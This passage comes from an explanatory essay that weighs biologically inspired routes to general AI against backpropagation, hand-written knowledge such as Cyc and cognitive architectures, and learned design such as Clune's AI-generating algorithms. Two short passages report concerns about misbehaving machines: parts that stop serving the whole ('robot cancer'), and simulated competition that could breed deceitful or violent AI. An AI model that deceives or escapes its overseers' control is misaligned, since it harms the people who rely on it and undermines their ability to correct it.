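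They then trained a small language model whose weights were all whole numbers, which backpropagation can't easily handle. With a population of 1,048,576, the model needed 3.40 bits to encode each byte of unseen text (fewer bits mean better predictions). A different type of network, trained with a basic form of backpropagation, needed 3.58 bits.

This is an impressive demonstration but a weak benchmark. Developers normally train language models with better versions of gradient descent than the one in the comparison, and good language models need less than one bit per byte. Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that predicting English letters and spaces from only the previous character takes about 3.3 bits each. Sarkar and colleagues also found that training from scratch needed large populations, which fits the argument about noise. On reasoning tasks, where they started from trained models, they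 report results competitive with GRPO.

They also prove that in very large networks, for a broad class of objectives and small enough random changes, the average update from evolution strategies approaches the gradient, which backpropagation calculates. In those conditions, evolution strategies take a lot of computation to estimate the same corrections. They are still useful where backpropagation doesn't apply, and they are easy to spread over many computers. Each computer has to share only its score, because the others can recreate its random changes from the seed that generated them.

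### Passing errors between neighbours

Backpropagation needs detailed information about the rest of the network. In the egg counter, the correction to the first weight depended on the value of the second. *μPC* (Innocenti, Achour and Buckley, 2025) explains that this is why many researchers believe brains can't use backpropagation. To update a connection near the eyes, a brain would need information about the strengths of connections many steps further on.

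*Predictive coding* is an alternative in which each part uses only information from its neighbours. Each layer tries to predict the activity of the next, and the network adds up the squared prediction errors into a quantity called the energy. For the egg counter, with *z* as the activity of the hidden neuron, one box as the input and 6 as the wanted output, it is

energy = ½(*z* − *w*₁)² + ½(6 − *w*₂*z*)².

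In the first phase of learning, the network holds the input and the desired output fixed and lets *z* settle where the energy is lowest. With weights of 2 and 1, *z* settles at 4, which splits the original error of 4 into an error of 2 at the hidden neuron and 2 at the output. In the second phase, each weight changes in proportion to the error at one end times the activity at the other. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first weight increases by 0.1 × 2 × 1 to 2.2, and the second by 0.1 × 2 × 4 to 1.8. This raises the output from 2 to 3.96, compared with 4.32 for the corresponding step of backpropagation.

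Neither weight's correction depended directly on the other weight's value. Information about the output still reached the first weight by changing the activity of the neuron between them. Feedback about the whole network can therefore travel through purely local steps, but the network needs time to settle before each correction.

This settling becomes difficult in deep networks. Innocenti and colleagues show that as layers are added, the energy forms something like a long, narrow valley, where small downhill steps make slow progress. Signals can also shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control as they pass between layers. By rescaling what each layer passes on, they fixed the second problem well enough to train networks with up to 128 layers. The results were competitive on simple image classification tasks, such as recognising handwritten digits.

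Other results are on a similar scale. *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks* (2025) reports accuracy comparable to backpropagation for networks with more than seven layers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of tiny photographs in 10 and 100 categories. A thesis, *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025), names large photograph collections as the main remaining challenge and language models as a more distant one. So local learning can work in deep networks, but nobody has yet shown that predictive coding can replace backpropagation where backpropagation has been most useful.

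Predictive coding may also differ less from backpropagation than it appears to. Innocenti and colleagues identify a special case, in simplified networks with random weights, where it effectively carries out backpropagation.

### Connections that run from the top down

All these methods use feedback to change weights. Brains also use feedback while perceiving. A smudged letter halfway between an H and an A looks like an H in "T_E" and an A in "C_T", because the word affects how we see the letter. In the brain, many connections run from later stages of processing back to earlier ones. Many artificial networks for recognising pictures have no such connections.

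In *Top-down feedback matters* (2025), Mashbayar Tugsbayar and colleagues built networks with top-down connections that adjusted how earlier layers responded, and gave them tasks that combined sight and sound. Networks whose connections followed the layout of the human brain relied slightly more on sight, as people do, and were no less accurate. Rearranging only the top-down connections changed how the networks behaved.

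Meng Lou and Yizhou Yu's *OverLoCK* (2025) uses a similar idea to improve accuracy. One part of the network forms a rough overview of a picture, which then guides another part as it examines the details. On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories of photograph, a small version scored 84.2%. ConvNeXt-B, a well-known network without this feedback, scored 83.8% with about three times as many weights. The two networks differ in other ways, so the feedback may not be the only reason for the better result.

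Both groups trained their networks by backpropagation, so the top-down connections supplement backpropagation rather than replace it. The researchers chose where the connections would run, and training set their strengths.

### When the larger scale predicts better

A word that changes how we see a letter is an example of a large-scale state affecting a small-scale one. Dehghani makes a stronger suggestion, that the large scale may supersede the small one as a cause. He cites Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi's *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro* (2013), which measures the strength of causes at different scales using *effective information*. To calculate it, you set a system to each of its possible states equally often and see how much your choice tells you about the next state:

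effective information = H(next state) − average H(next state, once you know which state you set).

H measures uncertainty in bits. If the possible outcomes have probabilities *p*, then H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, so four equally likely outcomes give 2 bits and a certain outcome gives 0.

Suppose a cat is in a house with three upstairs rooms and a cellar. Every minute, a cat upstairs goes to one of the upstairs rooms at random, possibly the one it is already in. A cat in the cellar stays there because the door is shut. If you put the cat in each of the four rooms equally often, it is equally likely to be in any of them a minute later, so the first term is 2 bits. When you put it upstairs, which is three-quarters of the time, the uncertainty about where it will be a minute later is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. When you put it in the cellar, there is no uncertainty. The average uncertainty is about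 1.19 bits, so the effective information is 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.

If you now merge the upstairs rooms into one state, the cat is either upstairs or in the cellar. If you put it in each equally often, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about its next state before you know where you put it, and none afterwards. The effective information is 1 bit, so the coarser description scores higher. Hoel and colleagues call this *causal emergence*.

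Causal emergence doesn't depend on randomness. If a cat upstairs always went to the same bedroom, the figures would again be 0.81 and 1. An ordinary computer program can therefore show it too.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected in 2017 that the gain comes from changing the interventions. The cat started upstairs 75% of the time in the four-room calculation, but only 50% of the time in the two-state one. If it starts upstairs 50% of the time in both calculations, both give 1 bit, and if it starts there 75% of the time in both, both give 0.81 bits. More generally, merging states can't increase the information if the interventions stay the same, because merging only discards detail.

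Hoel compares choosing a scale to choosing a code for a noisy telephone line. A good code gets more of the message through without improving the line. Someone studying floors can also reasonably test each floor equally often. In 2022 Renzo Comolatti and Hoel examined more than a dozen other measures of causation and found cases of causal emergence with all of them. The effect is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one formula, but this doesn't show that the larger scale exerts any influence of its own.

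The philosopher Jaegwon Kim's *causal exclusion* argument says that the whole has no effect beyond that of its parts. If a cat is in a particular upstairs bedroom, that is already enough to ensure that it will be upstairs a minute later, so the broader fact that it was upstairs adds no further cause. A common reply is that causes are whatever makes a difference. Moving the cat to another upstairs bedroom wouldn't change which floor it ends up on, but moving it to the cellar would, so "upstairs" better explains why it is still on that floor.

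That reply is convincing as an account of explanation, but it doesn't add a force that the detailed description left out, since anyone with the table of movements between rooms can work out the movements between floors. Dehghani and Levin go further and say that biological feedback hints at higher-level causal powers that cannot be reduced to lower-level interactions. Effective information can't support that claim, because researchers calculate the larger-scale behaviour from the smaller-scale rules.

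### What feedback means for a designer

In 1952, Ashby asked how a designer could specify the correct properties of each part if a part is correct only in relation to the others. He thought an adaptive system would have to be "assembled largely at random", with the designer settling its details statistically rather than planning each part.

Dehghani similarly says that a successful model should explain how to turn large-scale goals into rules for networks and individual neurons. Backpropagation does much of this for artificial networks. People write the goal as a formula, and backpropagation calculates a correction to every weight. Each correction is valid only for the network's current state, so people have to apply many in turn, and the method doesn't give them the finished weights in advance. This helps explain why developers of neural networks write recipes. But it doesn't rule out writing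 down suitable weights by another route, as anyone can for the egg counter.

The second meaning of non-local feedback gives even less reason to deny that a blueprint exists. Four lines describe the cat's movements completely, and the system still shows causal emergence. Engineers also rely on large-scale states when they design computers. In one common family of chips, any input below 0.8 volts counts as a 0 and any input above 2 volts counts as a 1. Because small variations in voltage don't matter, a designer can plan in terms of zeros and ones and ignore the electrons. This works because engineers chose those ranges and built the circuits to work within them. In a brain or a trained network, researchers first have to find out which large-scale states, if any, are as reliable.

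## Machines modelled on biological organisation

Dehghani advises designers to imitate the way living things are organised, with small units grouped into modules and modules grouped into larger ones. Dehghani supports this with a law about control, a limit on stability and a parable about watchmakers. None of these is specifically about living things, so we can check what each one implies for a machine.

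### Six gusts and three corrections

Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, set out the law of requisite variety, which limits how well any controller can do. Suppose gusts of wind push a boat 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 metres off course, and the helmsman can steer back by 0, 2 or 4 metres. At best, he can keep the boat either on course or one metre off. He can't reduce this to a single outcome, because he has only three corrections for six gusts, and using the same correction for two different gusts leaves the boat in two different places.

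Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the general formula:

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K,

where V(D), V(R) and V(E) are the variety of the disturbances, the responses and the outcomes. K is the variety that a passive buffer absorbs. Measured in bits, the boat has log₂ 6 − log₂ 3 = 1 bit left over, which means two outcomes. A channel so wide that a metre didn't matter would absorb that bit.

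Dehghani infers that an intelligent system needs a large number of components and connections. But the law is about the number of possible responses rather than the number of parts, and ten on/off switches allow 1,024 responses. The law also sets only a minimum requirement. A helmsman who picks at random from six corrections has enough variety but still steers badly. A large language model can produce an enormous variety of outputs, so the law gives no reason to prefer biological organisation to the conventional kind.

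### When connections make a system unstable

More parts and connections can also cause trouble. In 1970 Mark Gardner and Ashby simulated small systems wired at random. They found that these were stable up to a certain density of connections and then suddenly became unstable. Two years later the ecologist Robert May worked out the limit for large systems. *Stability of Ecological Systems* (2023) gives it as

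*σ*√(*SC*) < *d*.

*S* is the number of parts, *C* is the fraction of possible connections that exist, and *σ* is the typical strength of a connection. The parameter *d* measures how strongly each part returns to rest by itself, and we can set it to 1. A system is "stable" if it returns to rest after a small disturbance.

With a strength of 0.3 and a tenth of the possible connections, a system of 100 parts is stable, because 0.3 × √10 ≈ 0.95. Doubling the number of parts to 200 raises the result to 0.3 × √20 ≈ 1.34 and makes the system unstable. The square root appears because each part receives about *SC* pushes in random directions, which partly cancel. The system settles if the remaining push is weaker than each part's own tendency to return to rest.

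*Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) emphasises that May's calculation assumes random connections. A designer doesn't have to connect parts at random, and can make the connections weaker. At a strength of 0.2, the 200 parts are stable again. People who train neural networks routinely do something similar, shrinking the random starting weights in proportion to the square root of the number of inputs.

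She can also choose how pairs of parts affect each other. For example, when foxes increase, rabbits decrease, and the shortage of rabbits then reduces the number of foxes. For an interaction strength of 0.5 and a tenth of the possible connections, *Stability Criteria for Complex Ecosystems* (2011) gives a stability limit of 40 species for a random community and just over 300 for one made up of predators and prey.

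Dehghani relies on modules instead, as May had suggested. May considered systems of 12 species with 15% of the possible connections, which are almost never stable in Gardner and Ashby's simulations. If the same number of connections all fall within three groups of four species, the whole system is stable 35% of the time. But the groups have no connections with each other, so they are really three separate small systems.

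Later work has not shown that modules generally make systems more stable. Grilli, Rogers and Allesina (2016), in *Modularity and stability in ecological communities*, divided simulated communities of 1,000 species into two groups and varied how many interactions crossed between them. Modularity moderately increased stability when the groups were about the same size and the average interaction was harmful. Otherwise it had no effect or reduced stability. When larger species ate smaller ones, as in many food webs, the benefit almost disappeared. Freyre-González (2018), in *Evolutionary constraints on the complexity of genetic regulatory networks allow predictions*, cites theoretical studies in which modular and hierarchical networks were less stable than random ones, and adding layers of hierarchy tended to increase the risk of instability.

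Field studies look more favourable. According to the review *Networks as tools for defining emergent properties of microbiomes and their stability*, nearly all relevant studies of microbes link modularity with stability. But most of these studies concern soil, and some researchers count modularity itself as a sign of stability, so the agreement is less impressive.

Large natural systems can be stable. *Dynamic stability of complex networks* (2020) attributes this to patterns that arise from their wiring and dynamics together, and that a random model lacks. A designer can't get the same benefit just by grouping parts into modules.

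### Two watchmakers

Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) includes a parable about how quickly a complex thing can be assembled. Two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, both make watches with 1,000 parts. When the phone rings, they have to put down their work, and Tempus's unfinished watch falls apart. Hora first makes stable units of ten parts, then joins ten of these into a larger unit, and then joins ten larger units into a watch. This takes 111 assemblies per watch, but an interruption undoes only the one in progress.

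If the phone has a 1% chance of ringing at each step, Tempus gets through a whole watch only about once in 23,000 attempts, because 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.00004. Hora finishes a unit about nine times out of ten. Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, gives the expected number of steps for joining *k* parts:

steps = *T*(*T*ᵏ − 1)/(*T* − 1), where *T* = 1/0.99.

Tempus needs 2,316,257 steps per watch. Hora needs about 10.6 steps per assembly, or 1,174 per watch, which makes her 1,973 times faster. Simon estimated 4,000 times because he used the work lost per interruption instead of the work lost per assembly.

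Dehghani uses the parable to argue that modules make a system easier to repair and improve. They often do, but Hora is faster because he has safe places to stop. If Tempus had a clamp that secured his work after every tenth part, he would need only about 1,057 steps. Developers who train neural networks already protect their work in a similar way, by saving a copy of the weights at regular intervals and restarting from the latest copy if a computer fails.

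Hierarchy also has drawbacks. Saltzer notes that it may require more components or rule out a function someone needs, and that the right hierarchy can be hard to find among thousands of plausible wrong ones. Both watchmakers in the parable also know exactly what a finished watch looks like, so the parable supports using a modular blueprint more than it supports working without a blueprint.

### From tortoises to living robots

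In the late 1940s the neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter built small wheeled robots that he called tortoises. Each had a light sensor, a touch sensor and a circuit with two valves, the forerunners of transistors. A tortoise steered around obstacles, towards moderate light and away from bright light. When its battery ran low, bright light no longer repelled it, so it returned to the lamp in its hutch and recharged. A later model could acquire a conditioned reflex, like Pavlov's dogs. Walter designed the circuits himself, so this lifelike behaviour came from a plan that specified every part.

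In the 1980s Rodney Brooks at MIT objected to robots that built a detailed internal map before they moved. He instead connected sensors to motors through layers of simple behaviours. The bottom layer might stop the robot hitting things, while the next made it wander and could override the one below. Jonathan Connell built Herbert, a robot that found and collected empty drinks cans in the laboratory's offices. The six-legged Genghis walked over rough ground using 57 small control programs, none of which planned the walk as a whole. iRobot, a company Brooks co-founded, later sold millions of robot vacuum cleaners based on similar ideas. The philosopher David Kirsh argued in 1991 that the approach would not extend to tasks that require concepts, such as planning for things the robot can't currently sense.

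Other researchers left more of the design to evolution. In 1996 Dario Floreano and Francesco Mondada reported evolving the neural network of a small real robot over about ten days. They scored the robot for moving quickly and staying away from walls. It had a simulated battery that recharged in one corner, and it evolved to return there just before the charge ran out, although the score did not include charging. In 2000 Hod Lipson and Jordan Pollack evolved both the bodies and the controllers of crawling robots in simulation, then 3D-printed the best ones, which could crawl in reality. Dehghani sees intelligent behaviour in robots like these but says that AGI will require more than evolutionary robotics.

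Xenobots are living robots less than a millimetre across. Sam Kriegman and colleagues, including Levin, built them from frog skin and heart muscle cells, and the contracting muscle pushed them across a dish. Groups of them swept loose particles into piles, and when the researchers cut a xenobot open, it closed the wound. In 2021 the team reported that xenobots could also sweep loose frog cells into heaps that developed into new xenobots, as long as people kept supplying the cells.

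An evolutionary algorithm produced the xenobots' shape, but their ability to heal came from the frog cells they were made of. Xenobots are therefore better evidence of what cells can do than of how to give a machine the same ability.

### Guided by biology or matched to it later

Dehghani and Levin say the success of xenobots, convolutional networks and transformers validates their principles. If so, the biology should have helped someone design each system, not just resembled it afterwards.

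Convolutional networks partly pass this test. They apply the same small filters at every position in a picture and combine the results over several layers, so that early layers detect edges and later ones detect objects. Kunihiko Fukushima based a forerunner, published in 1980, on what David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had found in the visual cortex of cats. But their training method, backpropagation, didn't come from the biology, and most of these networks lack the top-down influence that Dehghani considers essential.

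Dehghani and Levin also cite work by Daniel Yamins and colleagues, whose networks predicted the activity of neurons in a macaque's visual cortex. This is evidence that the networks resemble the cortex, but the researchers had optimised them to recognise objects, not to match the neurons. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google tested transformers, which have much less cortex-like structure. The transformers did worse than comparable convolutional networks when trained on about a million pictures, but better when trained on hundreds of millions. The biological structure seems to be a useful assumption that enough data can replace.

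The history of the transformer fits their case less well. Google researchers introduced it in 2017 for translating text. It uses *self-attention*, which calculates how much each word should affect the network's representation of every other word. Six years later, Leo Kozachkov and colleagues proposed that neurons and astrocytes could carry out the same calculation together. Astrocytes are star-shaped brain cells that each touch a great many synapses, so a single astrocyte could combine signals from all of them. This hypothesis played no part in the invention of the transformer. Dehghani and Levin say that adding astrocyte-like elements could improve learning, robustness and energy use, but they have not demonstrated this.

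Their own "HomeoDynamic" project comes closer to supporting their argument. They used evolutionary search to find sparse networks that were better at predicting chaotic systems. But they give no figures, and the task is narrow.

### Five principles and what they would require

Pezzulo and Levin offer a fuller list of principles, drawn from all of life and not only from brains. (The company that sponsors research in Levin's laboratory is Astonishing Labs.)

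| Principle | Example in nature | What a machine would need |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A bacterium finds its own food from the start | To learn by acting, set some of its own goals and maintain itself |
| Self-assembly from active parts | Cells that can each respond and adapt form a body | Parts that make decisions, join up and change roles |
| Continuous rebuilding | A flatworm regrows its head | To revise its memories, models and structure while protecting its main goals |
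| Use of physical constraints | An animal's legs swing partly under gravity | A body or hardware whose physics does some of the work |
| Pervasive signalling | A salamander's tail becomes a limb in a new place | Goals for the whole that change what the parts do |

Barium destroys a flatworm's head, but the worm grows a new one that works in barium, after changing the activity of only a handful of genes out of tens of thousands. Pezzulo and Levin say the worm's ancestors had never faced this problem. In the salamander, a tail grafted onto the animal's side slowly turns into a limb, and cells at the undamaged tip of the tail become fingers. Something about the cells' position in the body must be changing what they do.

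Engineers have already built partial versions of these abilities. In self-play, a program improves by playing against itself, and in continual learning, a network keeps training on new tasks. Neuromorphic chips exploit constraints, as do networks with physical laws built in. But Pezzulo and Levin point out that people usually still choose the architecture and the objective. They report no measurements of a machine built on all five principles, but propose tests for future work, such as disturbing a system to see whether it still reaches its goal.

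Some of the principles would also make a machine harder to control. Cancer occurs when cells stop serving the body and multiply independently, and Pezzulo and Levin say the only reason "robot cancer" isn't a problem today is that machine parts have so little autonomy. They also acknowledge that it is unclear how anyone could reliably evaluate a machine that can rewrite both its software and its hardware.

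### Tests against ordinary networks

Comparisons on shared tasks mostly test one biological idea at a time, as with the evolution strategies and top-down networks in the previous section. Both still relied on ordinary training.

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which Guan Wang and colleagues published in 2025, is a more direct test of hierarchy. It connects a slow module for abstract planning to a fast one for details, loosely based on the different timescales of brain activity. ARC Prize found that it solved 32% of a private set of Chollet's earlier grid puzzles. That was remarkable for a model with only 27 million weights, though much larger models had already scored higher.

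ARC Prize then replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of about the same size, and the score on public puzzles changed by only a few percentage points. Much of the benefit came from making the model refine its answer repeatedly. Later that year Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau dropped the hierarchy and the biological justification, and got a better score with a single network of 7 million weights. Biology may have helped the first team think of a good design, but the hierarchy they took from it contributed little to the score.

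### Repair, energy and scale

The programme looks best when a machine has to cope with damage. In 2015 Antoine Cully and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm in simulation to map about 13,000 ways for a six-legged robot to walk. When they broke or removed a leg, the robot tried promising gaits from the map, updating its predictions after each attempt, until it found one that was good enough. It was walking again in under two minutes, without being told what was wrong. This is the kind of trial and error Dehghani recommends, although it required a great deal of computation in advance.

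Low energy use is another attraction. On Dehghani and Levin's figures, 100 billion neurons firing once a second at 10⁻¹⁰ joules each use 10 watts, and 10¹⁵ synapses at 10⁻¹⁴ joules each use another 10. At 20 watts, a brain uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in 20 years. David Patterson and colleagues estimated in 2021 that training GPT-3 used 1,287 megawatt-hours. The comparison somewhat overstates the brain's advantage, because developers can copy a trained model, while each child has to learn from scratch.

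Neuromorphic chips are designed to save energy by sending signals only when something changes. In 2021 Mike Davies and colleagues at Intel reviewed results from the company's own Loihi chip. They reported that conventional deep networks gained little or nothing from running on it, while some networks designed to work more like brains used orders of magnitude less energy than they would on ordinary hardware.

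The main objection is that nobody has built a generally capable machine this way. The tortoises, Genghis and the xenobots each do a handful of things, whereas conventionally trained models can write programs, answer questions on most subjects and play games they haven't seen before. The biological programme has had far less money and computing power, as its defenders can fairly point out. But before the largest investments in language models, developers had evidence that performance improved predictably with size and data, and no comparable evidence exists for self-assembling machines or evolved robots. Dehghani and Levin themselves list scaling as an unsolved difficulty, and warn that biology "should inspire, not constrain" design.

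Brooks used the timing of evolution to argue for patience. It took more than three billion years to get from single cells to insects, but less than half a billion to get from insects to people. He concluded that moving and sensing are the hard part, and that reasoning should follow fairly easily once machines can do both. Abilities may well have evolved in that order, but engineers have not produced them in that order. Language models were writing essays and computer programs well before any robot could reliably tidy an unfamiliar kitchen.

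## Writing the solution down versus learning it

Designers who give up on a blueprint can imitate biology or let the machine learn. To judge the second option, we need to know how people fared when they tried to write intelligence down. In a 2017 essay, Dehghani asks whether early AI, which applied written rules to symbols, never became general simply because nobody knew how to build a database of common sense. He leaves the question open, but one team has spent four decades trying to build such a database.

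### Forty years of common sense

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat started the Cyc project in 1984. His staff would write down common knowledge that encyclopaedias leave out, such as the fact that nobody can be in two places at once. Lenat expected Cyc to learn the rest by reading once it had enough of this knowledge.

Lenat and Marcus (2023) explain in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* how the staff chose what to write. They looked for sentences that rely on the reader's common sense, such as "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet". Readers know the wet head is the horse's, because barns don't have heads. A member of staff would write that horses have heads, then widen the rule as far as it still usually held, in this case to animals. Widening rules saved a lot of work. Telling Cyc separately that a moose is not a mouse, and so on for every pair of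 10,000 kinds of living thing, would take around a hundred million rules. Instead, the staff gave Cyc the standard biological classification and a single rule to assume that two groups don't overlap unless one belongs to the other.

Suppose someone watches their daughter take her first step, and you ask Cyc whether that person is smiling. Cyc assumes they aren't and looks for a contradiction. It reasons that a daughter is a child, people love their children, a first step is an accomplishment, an accomplishment by someone you love makes you happy, and happy people smile. This contradicts the assumption, so Cyc answers yes, and it can print every step. But the rules are only usually true, so the chance of an error grows with the length of the argument. Lenat and Marcus say that Cyc often produces arguments of a hundred steps. If each step were 99% reliable and the errors were independent, all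 hundred would hold only 37% of the time.

Speed was a harder problem. Cyc once fell back on a general theorem prover that could in principle tackle any question. The prover timed out on more than a million queries in a row, so the team switched it off around 2013, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster. Cyc answers questions with over 1,100 special-purpose reasoners, including one for quadratic equations and one for balancing chemical equations. When Cyc was too slow at a new job, the staff asked human experts what shortcuts they took, and often wrote another reasoner.

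In *CYC* (1995), Lenat reported that a hundred person-years of work had produced about a million hand-written rules, or 10,000 per person-year. Liu's obituary for the project, *Cyc*, gives later totals of 30 million rules and 2,000 person-years, or 15,000 per person-year. These are round numbers, and rules differ in how much they cover, but the rate should have risen far more if Cyc had begun to learn by itself.

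Cyc has paying customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes it flagging a possible case of insider trading after learning from an organisational chart that two people had once sat next to each other. But Liu finds no evidence of general intelligence in Cyc. The knowledge base is proprietary, as *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) points out, so outsiders can't easily check.

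*A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025) is more sympathetic. It says researchers still haven't settled how far a system can get without hand-written common sense, though it acknowledges great progress on many of Cyc's original uses, such as machine translation. Cyc is only one project, with one logical language and one management. Still, it partly answers Dehghani's question, because people built a very large database of common sense and it did not lead to general intelligence.

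### Designs for a whole mind

*Cognitive architectures* are a less laborious kind of specification. Their designers write the mechanisms of thought, such as memory and decision-making, and add the knowledge separately. John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom began one of the best known, Soar, in the early 1980s. In Soar, if-then rules suggest actions and other rules rank them. When the rules don't determine which action to take, Soar works on that choice as a separate problem and stores the result as a new rule.

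A delivery robot running the cognitive architecture Soar might reach a junction with no rule for choosing between two corridors. It simulates both, finds that the left one ends at a locked door, and goes right. It also stores a rule for turning right there when that door is locked, so it doesn't have to repeat the simulation. The robot has learned something, but Soar needs a lot of knowledge to start from. In a 1997 military exercise, a Soar program flew simulated American aircraft on hundreds of missions, using more than 5,000 rules that people had written about flying and combat. Iuliia Kotseruba and John Tsotsos reviewed 84 cognitive architectures in 2018, and none of them has become a generally capable machine.

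In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) proposed designing a mind in five levels: code, sensory modalities (systems for handling senses such as sight and sound), concepts, thoughts and deliberation. He blamed AI's failures on "physics envy", the hope that one simple principle would explain intelligence. He compared intelligence to a body, which stops working entirely when the heart is removed, rather than just becoming less efficient.

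Yudkowsky agrees with Dehghani that evolution finds good solutions but rarely the best ones. He draws the opposite conclusion, that people should be able to do better. Evolution can't plan, so it struggles to introduce several parts that are useful only together, whereas a designer can add them all at once. If the genes for a retina, lens, cornea, iris and optic nerve each occurred independently in 20% of animals, only one animal in 3,125 would have a complete eye.

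That is an advantage only for a designer who knows which five parts to add. Nobody has built a general AI to Yudkowsky's plan. The most general systems so far are stacks of one kind of block, the transformer, trained largely to predict text, which is closer to the single principle he warned against. He could reply that training produces the specialised parts inside the network. If so, a mind does contain the specialised parts he described, but he was wrong to think people would have to design them.

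In 2022, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed a compromise in which people specify six modules and how they connect, and training fills them in. One module perceives the surroundings, one predicts what will happen next, one scores how undesirable an outcome would be, one holds short-term memory and one proposes actions. The sixth, the configurator, prepares the others for the task at hand. The predictor works with compressed representations instead of pictures so that it can leave out irrelevant detail, just as a driver needs to know where the next car will be but not how every leaf will move.

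The best-documented test is V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in June 2025. Researchers trained it on over a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of robot recordings. To control a robot arm, it predicts the results of many possible movements and selects those that should bring the arm closest to a picture of the goal. On robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of the training data, it moved a cup to the right place in 80% of attempts and a box in 65%. But people gave it pictures of the intermediate steps, so the experiment didn't test how the configurator would learn to break a task into steps, a question LeCun's 2022 paper had left open.

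### A child instead of an adult

In 1950, Alan Turing estimated how long it would take to program a machine to pass for human in conversation. He guessed that the machine might need about a billion binary digits of program and data, and he wrote about a thousand digits a day. At that rate, sixty people could finish in fifty years if they threw nothing away. That is 3,000 person-years, the same order of magnitude as Cyc's 2,000.

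Turing suggested a quicker way: write a program that simulates a child's mind, then educate it. He hoped that a child's brain contained little mechanism and "lots of blank sheets", which looks optimistic given how much animals can do from birth. He also foresaw that the teacher would often know very little about what was going on inside the pupil.

Kristinn Thórisson, an AI researcher in Reykjavik, has developed a similar argument in more detail. He calls the usual way of building AI *constructionist*, because programmers assemble the system piece by piece. The designer of a thermostat decides that temperature matters, what range to expect and what each reading means. The thermostat can't discover that an open window matters too. A general machine has to work out for itself which inputs are relevant, so building the finished system by hand defeats the purpose. Thórisson's *constructivist*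 alternative is to write a small starting program that can extend and reorganise itself. He and Eric Nivel led the work on one such system, AERA, which learned to take part in a simple interview after watching people do it for about 20 hours. Nobody has shown that AERA's method scales to a wide range of tasks.

Neural networks did scale, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, offered an explanation in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that researchers keep building their own understanding of a problem into their systems, which helps at first, but that general methods able to use more computing power eventually overtake these systems. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, the same budget buys about a thousand times as much after twenty years, while the researchers' understanding has grown much less. Sutton's examples include chess, Go, speech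 recognition and computer vision.

The chess example is weak because Deep Blue also relied on hand-written knowledge. Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within days that human ingenuity had only moved elsewhere. People no longer wrote descriptions of cats, but they did design networks that treat a cat the same way wherever it appears in a picture. Sutton's lesson concerns which kind of human contribution lasts, and doesn't show that machines can do without human contributions altogether.

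### An algorithm that makes the algorithm

In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) classed most neural-network research as a "manual" path to general AI, because researchers invent components one at a time and someone must eventually combine dozens or hundreds of them. Components that work well separately may interfere with each other, and finding the one at fault would be very hard. He proposed instead an *AI-generating algorithm*, which learns as much of the design as possible, and described three pillars of this approach.

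The first part of Clune's proposal is to search for architectures automatically. The second is to learn the learning algorithm, for instance by training a network on many tasks until it gets better at picking up new ones. The third, which Clune considers the hardest, is to generate the training environments. In POET, a system he helped build, simulated robots learn to cross obstacle courses while the program keeps altering the courses. The program discards a new course if it is too hard for every robot or too easy for any of them, and starts each course it keeps with a copy of the robot that does best on it. A robot stuck on one course can be replaced by a robot that learned something useful on another.

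Clune argues against defining a measure of intelligence and training for it directly. Such a measure gives no guidance at the start, since selecting bacteria by their performance on IQ tests would get nowhere. It can also lead the search away from useful work. Microwave ovens came from radar research, which someone trying to heat food faster would probably not have funded. He therefore prefers a process that keeps generating varied challenges. He admits that he doesn't know how to specify which challenges are worth generating, though he suggests favouring those where earlier training helps and there is still something to learn.

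Clune gives three main reasons to think his path may be faster. Learned systems have replaced hand-designed ones before, most clearly in computer vision, where researchers spent years designing detectors for edges and textures that networks now learn. His approach can easily use more computing power. It has also worked once before, when evolution produced people, although that took a planet and billions of years.

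Clune conceded that the AI-generating path uses computing power less efficiently than the manual path, and that nobody yet had as much as it would need. He also thought it was more dangerous, because a researcher might not realise until afterwards that the right ingredients had come together, and because simulated worlds that reward ruthless competition could produce deceitful or violent machines. On balance he still favoured the AI-generating path, but with high uncertainty.

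AI development since 2019 has not closely followed either path. People chose the architectures and learning rules of the most general systems, but these systems have far fewer separate components than Clune's list suggested. Their varied training material came mostly from human writing rather than generated environments. Clune had allowed for both possibilities, saying that a few components might be enough and that an environment generator might draw on the internet.

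### What search has designed

Researchers have since made progress on Clune's second pillar. A reinforcement-learning rule determines how an agent changes in response to the rewards its actions earn, and people normally write this rule. In *Nature* in 2025, Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind described one that a machine had discovered. Their rule is a neural network that takes in an agent's recent predictions, actions and rewards, and produces targets for the agent to move towards. Many agents learned to play games using the current version of the rule, and the researchers' program then adjusted the rule so that agents using it would earn more reward.

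After training on 57 Atari games, the rule scored 13.86 on a scale where a human tester scores 1, higher than every hand-designed rule in the comparison. It also beat them on ProcGen, a set of games that the search hadn't used. But on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, a version trained on 103 games and tasks only came close to the hand-designed MuZero. People still chose the games, the reward and the networks' architecture.

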